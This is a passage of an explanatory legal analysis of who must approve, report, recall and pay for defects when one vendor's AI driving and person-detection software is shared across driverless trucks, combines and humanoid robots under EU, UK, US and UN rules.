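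As of December 2026, the regulation has passed a first vote, in June, but is not yet in force. On July 30 the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, Regulation No. 185, to the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. A country can still give notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

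The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It doesn't cover tractors or combines. At a meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on tests with a pass mark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the final version the same way.

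This approach suits trained models, because passing a fixed list of tests proves little about them. But a truck maker applying for approval then needs a safety case for software that another firm wrote, and may be unable to produce one if that firm withholds its test results.

EU vehicle law defines the manufacturer as the firm that takes responsibility for the whole approval, even if others designed or built parts of the vehicle. That is normally the company whose name is on the truck. A firm that converts finished trucks can apply as the manufacturer of the conversion stage. The meaning of "manufacturer" under the UN regulation was still under discussion in early 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a February paper from Japan on how to interpret the term.

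A truck maker in the EU can seek approval without waiting for the UN regulation, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out procedures and technical requirements for approving the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. Approval covers the vehicle's design, and each country's traffic law still determines where it may drive itself.

The United Kingdom separates responsibility for the driving from responsibility for the vehicle. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to meet its obligations, but it need not have built the vehicle, so a software vendor could fill this role for a truck that someone else makes. The Act also provides for a licensed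 operator for journeys with nobody on board who could take over. The scheme isn't fully in operation yet, and in 2025 the government said it planned to complete it in the second half of 2027.

The UK's arrangement best fits a shared stack because the firm that knows the software answers for it. But a vendor can't make a truck safe if the truck maker changes the brakes without telling the vendor, so the vendor would need a contractual right to hear about such changes.

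The United States has no comparable federal approval. Vehicle makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and states decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) describe Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a companion to the UN regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. The companion regulation binds vehicle makers only once a country writes it into national law. The US Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited public comment on the proposal. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving on July 31, 2026, and will accept comments until July 31, 2027.

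### Approval of combines, quarry machines and robots

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers combines and humanoid robots and replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It excludes road vehicles, farm tractors and machines specially designed for military use, but covers machinery mounted on a road vehicle or tractor. A vendor that sells one driving system for both tractors and combines therefore has to deal with two bodies of law.

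In January 2026 the farm machinery association CEMA and other industry groups asked for a delay to the regulation's cybersecurity provisions (CEMA, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026). The official text as consolidated on May 29, 2026 still has the January date for the whole regulation.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer is the firm that makes a machine, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A firm that builds machines for its own use also counts. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documents, signs a declaration that the machine meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark. A robot that lacks only the software for its intended job is already a machine in law, so a company that ships humanoids and leaves the customer to load that software is still the robots' manufacturer.

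The vendor can be a manufacturer too. Under the regulation, software is a "safety component" if it performs a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the vendor places it on the market independently. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place. Software that stops a combine when someone is in the way probably qualifies, because a farmer could drive the combine without it. A complete driving system for a robot that can't move without it may not qualify.

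How closely an outsider checks the software depends on how the firms sell it and whether it keeps learning:

- **The software is "self-evolving", uses machine learning and performs a safety function.** A notified body, an independent assessor that a government has designated, must examine it. This applies whether the vendor sells the software separately or the maker builds it into the machine, but in the second case the notified body examines only that system. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's machinery expert group, confirm that its involvement is obligatory.
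- **The software doesn't evolve, and the vendor sells it separately as a device for detecting people.** The vendor can assess it without outside help if it fully applies official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standards exist, it needs a notified body.
- **The software doesn't evolve, and the combine maker builds it in.** Combines aren't on the list of machines that need special procedures, so the maker can assess the whole machine itself.

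The rule's scope therefore depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A vendor of a shared stack usually trains its model in a data centre and installs a fixed copy. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only machines that keep learning while in use, so a fixed model would fall outside it. The regulation supports this reading by requiring manufacturers to consider dangers from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and by restricting what the machine may change during a "learning phase".

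A broad reading would cover any trained model that performs a safety function. The regulation requires an outside assessment partly because it is unclear how to assess the risks of new technology, and this is as true of a fixed model that misses crouching people as of one that is still learning. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it would let a combine maker approve its own AI person detector. The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question. According to IBF Solutions, the guide is due in the fourth quarter of 2026, but so far only draft chapters on selected requirements are available.

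A firm that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after its sale can also become its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new danger or increases an existing one. The danger must also require either new protective devices that need changes to the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

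Suppose a European quarry hires a vendor to automate ten old haul trucks, as Heidelberg Materials is doing in Australia. The trucks can now set off with nobody in the cab, so they need a system that detects people and applies the brakes. The conversion is probably a substantial modification. Whoever carries it out takes on the full duties of a manufacturer for those trucks, and the contract should state whether that is the quarry or the vendor. A monthly software update that the trucks' original maker planned from the start would not count as a substantial modification.

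### Where the EU's AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes some AI that performs safety functions in products. Machinery makers had expected to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves the detailed requirements to each industry's own law. Road vehicles and farm tractors were already in that part.

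The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. They must provide consistent protection and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Until then, a combine with an AI person detector must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but not the AI Act's requirements for AI.

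The table shows which firm has to demonstrate safety in the EU, and where the law stands in early December 2026.

| Product | Main EU rules | Firm responsible for approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car or truck | Vehicle approval rules, with UN Regulation No. 185 to follow | Vehicle maker, or the firm that converts a finished vehicle | EU rules in force; UN regulation expected at the end of January 2027 |
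| Farm tractor | Separate approval law for tractors | Tractor maker | In force |
| Combine, quarry machine or humanoid | Machinery Directive, then Machinery Regulation | Machine maker, or the firm that substantially modifies the machine | The regulation takes over on January 20, 2027 |
| Safety software sold separately for machinery | Machinery Regulation | Vendor | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
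| High-risk AI in machinery | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | The same firm as for the machine or safety component | Must apply by August 2, 2028 |

### Who reports and repairs defects

In the United States, a maker of vehicles or vehicle equipment that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. The law treats a defect in a part that came with a new vehicle as a defect in the vehicle, so the vehicle maker can't leave the report and remedy to its supplier.

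Under the reporting rule, if a defective part is in only one company's vehicles, a report from either that company or the supplier satisfies the duty for both. If it is in vehicles from several companies, the supplier has to report the part and each vehicle maker has to report its own vehicles. A defect in software shared by three truck makers would therefore require four reports, one from the vendor and one from each maker. NHTSA can then see that the three recalls have a common cause.

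So far the developers of driverless software have usually filed their own recalls. Pony.ai filed a recall for three vehicles in 2022 after one of its cars hit a road divider. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In February 2024 Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles after two hit the same towed pickup truck. Waymo filed that recall even though Jaguar had built the cars. Tesla, which makes both the car and the software, recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over its driver-assistance system.

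These cases are only a partial guide to a shared stack. Pony.ai, Cruise and Waymo ran the affected cars themselves, so they could install the new software without asking anyone. A vendor that supplies software to a truck maker may have to persuade the truck maker that a defect exists, and the truck maker may have to find owners in several countries.

Crash reporting in the United States is separate from recalls and does not depend on anyone having found a defect. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required named companies, including vehicle makers, software developers and fleet operators, to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

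The United States has no equivalent of NHTSA for combines or factory humanoids. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, requires employers to report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. It has limited power to enforce rules on small farms. An OSHA report describes an injury at one workplace, and the software vendor has no duty to file one. If a humanoid is a consumer product, its manufacturer must report serious hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

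The European Union comes closer to one system for all these machines. Under its Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the product endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities in every member state where it sold the product. These duties apply to makers of combines and humanoid robots, and to vendors that sell safety components under their own names. Makers of "partly completed machinery", which could include a retrofit kit with its own computer and steering motor, have much the same duties.

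A vendor that only supplies code for the combine maker to build in may have no duty of its own to report a defect to the authorities. The vendor could therefore have to report a defect under one deal but not the same defect under another, depending on whether it placed the software on the market independently.

The duty also arises only when a product breaks the rules, so an accident alone does not trigger it. A combine maker could decide that an injury was the worker's fault and report nothing. The changes due by August 2028 may close this gap, because the new AI requirements must reflect the existing rules in the European Union's AI Act on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

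### Records that help to find the cause

From January 20, 2027, a new machine in the EU must be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation and must collect evidence of changes to that software. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For "self-evolving" machines, records of how the software made safety decisions must be kept for one year.

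Under the Machinery Regulation, both records serve only to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. The authority can also ask for source code if it needs the code to check compliance. A combine maker might be unable to answer if it can't obtain the vendor's code or explain the vendor's log, so it should secure access before the first sale.

A worker injured in a serious accident may spend most of the following year in hospital and then have another two years to bring a claim under EU product liability law. By the end of that first year, the manufacturer may lawfully have deleted the decision record. The vendor and machine maker can prevent this cheaply with a contract that requires both to preserve all data from any event that injures someone.

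### Compensation under the EU's new liability law

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, allows people to claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Earlier texts gave the date as December 9, but the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. A truck that reaches the market on December 9 is therefore covered, while one sold on December 5 normally remains under the old law, even if it injures someone in 2030.

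EU countries have to put the directive into national law. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), would be the first full reform of the country's product liability law since 1989. Parliament held the first reading on March 4, and the law is planned to take effect on December 9, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. The bill was still in parliament in June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

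The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether it is built into a machine, downloaded or used through the cloud. The machine maker is liable if the machine is defective. The software vendor is also liable if its software caused the defect and the machine maker built it in or agreed to its use. Each firm is then liable for the whole loss. If a court puts the loss at €900,000, the injured person can collect all of it from either firm, which can then try to recover a share from the other.

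Assumptions of use can help the vendor defend itself, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the machine maker's instructions. In the earlier example, the combine's brakes respond more slowly than the vendor's manual requires, so the vendor can argue that the combine's design caused the injury. The argument is much weaker if the vendor's engineers helped install the software and saw the brake measurements.

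The end of Germany's liability ceiling matters more for shared software than for most products. Until now, German law has capped a manufacturer's strict liability for deaths and injuries from one defect at €85 million in total. Damages from a defect common to cars, trucks and robots could reach that figure, while those from a brake defect in one truck model might never do so. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), lists the removal of ceilings among the main changes, along with the wider definition of a product and new duties to disclose evidence.

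### Updates, modifications and evidence

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, provided that this is within the manufacturer's control. A machine maker that authorises the vendor to send updates keeps this control. If an update in 2029 stops a combine from detecting people in dust, neither firm can avoid liability by showing that the combine was safe when it left the factory in 2027.

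If the vendor corrects a fault in trucks but doesn't offer the correction to owners of a combine that needs it to stay safe, the missing update can itself make the combine defective. The manufacturer isn't responsible in the same way if an owner refuses to install an available update.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability for damage caused by a part it didn't change. If a major update substantially modifies a machine sold before December 9, 2026, the modified machine counts as newly placed on the market, and the new law applies to it.

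Injured people used to have serious difficulty proving their claims, because the manufacturer had the recordings and the knowledge to interpret them. Under the directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see the code. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

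This puts pressure on both firms. A combine maker can't disclose data that only the vendor holds, but a worker can sue the vendor too. If the vendor refuses to explain its model, the court may presume that the product was defective.

### How American liability differs

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Most states allow claims for defective products without proof of carelessness, though design claims often depend on whether a safer design was reasonable. A component supplier is usually liable if the component was defective. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product and the integration caused the defect. Engineers at a driving-system vendor normally work closely with the machine maker, so the vendor would find it hard to claim that it merely delivered a part.

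American courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product. The question matters less when the software comes inside a truck, because a truck is certainly a product. American claimants also have broad rights to demand documents from the other side before trial, so they depend less on special rules like those in the new directive.

States differ on whether each defendant owes the full sum. In Florida, each generally owes only its own share. In August 2025 a jury there considered a fatal crash in which the driver of a Tesla had been using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share of the fault at 33%, making Tesla's part about $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, which are not available under the EU directive.

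The difference matters if a vendor goes bankrupt. Suppose the vendor is 70% at fault for a €1 million loss and the truck maker 30%. Under the EU rule, the truck maker has to pay the victim the full €1 million and may never recover the vendor's share. Under a rule like Florida's, it pays €300,000, and the victim bears the rest of the loss.

### What a contract can and can't settle

A contract can determine which firm finally bears the cost of an injury claim, but under the EU directive it can't reduce what the injured person may claim. Large suppliers to carmakers warn investors in their annual reports that customers may demand that they contribute to the cost of recalls, repairs and injury claims. The public announcements of Applied Intuition's deals don't cover who would pay these costs.

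The usual tool is an indemnity, a promise by one firm to reimburse the other. In an invented example, a combine maker pays €500,000 for technicians to repair 1,000 machines and €3 million to injured people. The vendor has promised to reimburse losses from its software up to the value of a year's licence fees, €2 million, so the combine maker bears the remaining €1.5 million.

A shared stack makes such promises less reliable. If the same defect affects ten machine makers with similar contracts, the vendor owes €20 million at once. With €8 million in cash and insurance, it could pay each maker only 40% of what it promised. A machine maker should therefore ask how much insurance the vendor has for one defect across all its customers. The EU directive also allows a machine maker to agree not to seek reimbursement from a very small software firm. Such an agreement can help a start-up win its first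 customer, but it leaves the maker with the whole loss.

The firms also have to agree on how to decide whose function failed. Tesla and Mobileye, which supplied its camera technology, disagreed in public after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck that was crossing the road. Mobileye said this generation of emergency braking was meant to prevent collisions with vehicles ahead and could not yet handle a vehicle crossing the car's path. Tesla initially said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

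Tesla and Mobileye soon ended their partnership, and each blamed the other for the break. Both accounts of the crash could be true, because Mobileye's part may have worked as designed in a car that still failed to stop. The NTSB found that the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention had caused the crash. It added that Tesla's design had allowed the driver to rely on Autopilot too much and use it on roads it wasn't intended for. A clause that makes the vendor pay only if its software "malfunctions" would be little use in such a case. The contract would also have to cover operating conditions, warnings and how the maker advertises the system.

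### One blind spot and three injuries in Germany

Suppose a vendor's person detector often misses people who are crouching, and three different makers use it in a driverless taxi, a combine and a humanoid. All three machines reach the German market in March 2027. That summer, the taxi hits a pedestrian tying a shoe, the combine hits a farm worker, and the humanoid knocks over a warehouse worker, injuring all three people. Assume that Germany's liability bill and the UN regulation have taken effect as planned, that the taxi has approval under the UN regulation, and that the makers of the combine and the humanoid built the detector into their products.

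| Question | Pedestrian | Farm worker | Warehouse worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must repair the defect? | Taxi maker | Combine maker | Humanoid maker |
| Who informs the product authority? | Taxi maker | Combine maker | Humanoid maker |
| Who reports the accident itself? | Taxi maker, through its monitoring of vehicles in service | Farm, to its accident insurer | Warehouse firm, to its accident insurer |
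| Who pays first? | Insurer of the taxi's owner | Farm workers' accident insurer | Warehouse workers' accident insurer |
| Who may pay in the end? | Taxi maker and vendor | Combine maker and vendor | Humanoid maker and vendor |

**The pedestrian** has the easiest claim. In Germany, the owner who keeps a vehicle in use must have insurance and is liable for injuries it causes in traffic, even without fault. When the vehicle is driving itself, this liability is limited to €10 million in total for all the people injured in one accident. The pedestrian can claim directly from the insurer without proving that the software was defective. The insurer can then seek the money from the taxi maker or the vendor. The taxi maker must correct the defect and inform the vehicle authority, and the vendor will probably write the correction.

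**The farm worker** claims first from the statutory accident insurer for agriculture, which pays for treatment and part of the lost income but not for pain and suffering. Under German law, the worker generally cannot claim damages from the farm unless the farm caused the injury on purpose. The special liability for vehicles in traffic may not apply either, because German courts can treat a machine working in a field as a tool rather than a vehicle in traffic.

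The worker can still claim against the combine maker and the vendor. Suppose the full loss is €400,000 and the accident insurer pays €300,000. The worker can seek the remaining €100,000 from either firm, and the insurer can seek its €300,000 from either firm too. Neither the worker nor the insurer has to know how the firms divided responsibility in their contract.

Even if the combine maker's manual told the farm to keep people out of the field, that is unlikely to be a full defence. The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to remove or reduce dangers before it relies on warnings, and to allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a worker crouching beside a combine to clear a blockage.

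**The warehouse worker** is in much the same position, with a different accident insurer. That could change if someone had altered the robot, for example if an installation firm had to add a scanner and rewrite the safety controls so that the humanoid could carry heavier loads than its maker had planned. The firm would probably become the manufacturer of the modified robot. It would have to repair and report defects, and the injured worker could also claim from it. The vendor would remain liable for a blind spot that its detector had from the start.

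The vendor is the only firm connected to all three accidents, yet it has no entry of its own in the first three rows of the table. If it had sold the detector to the combine and humanoid makers as a separate safety component, it would have had to correct the detector and inform the machinery authorities itself. As it is, the taxi maker reports to the vehicle authority, which doesn't supervise combines or robots. The other two makers must act once they have reason to believe their machines are unsafe, but they may not hear about the taxi accident.

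German negligence law gives the vendor a reason to warn them. It requires manufacturers, including component makers, to monitor how their products perform in use and to warn of serious dangers. If the pedestrian's accident happened in June and the vendor had still given no warning when the combine hit the farm worker in August, the worker could use that silence as evidence that the vendor had been careless.
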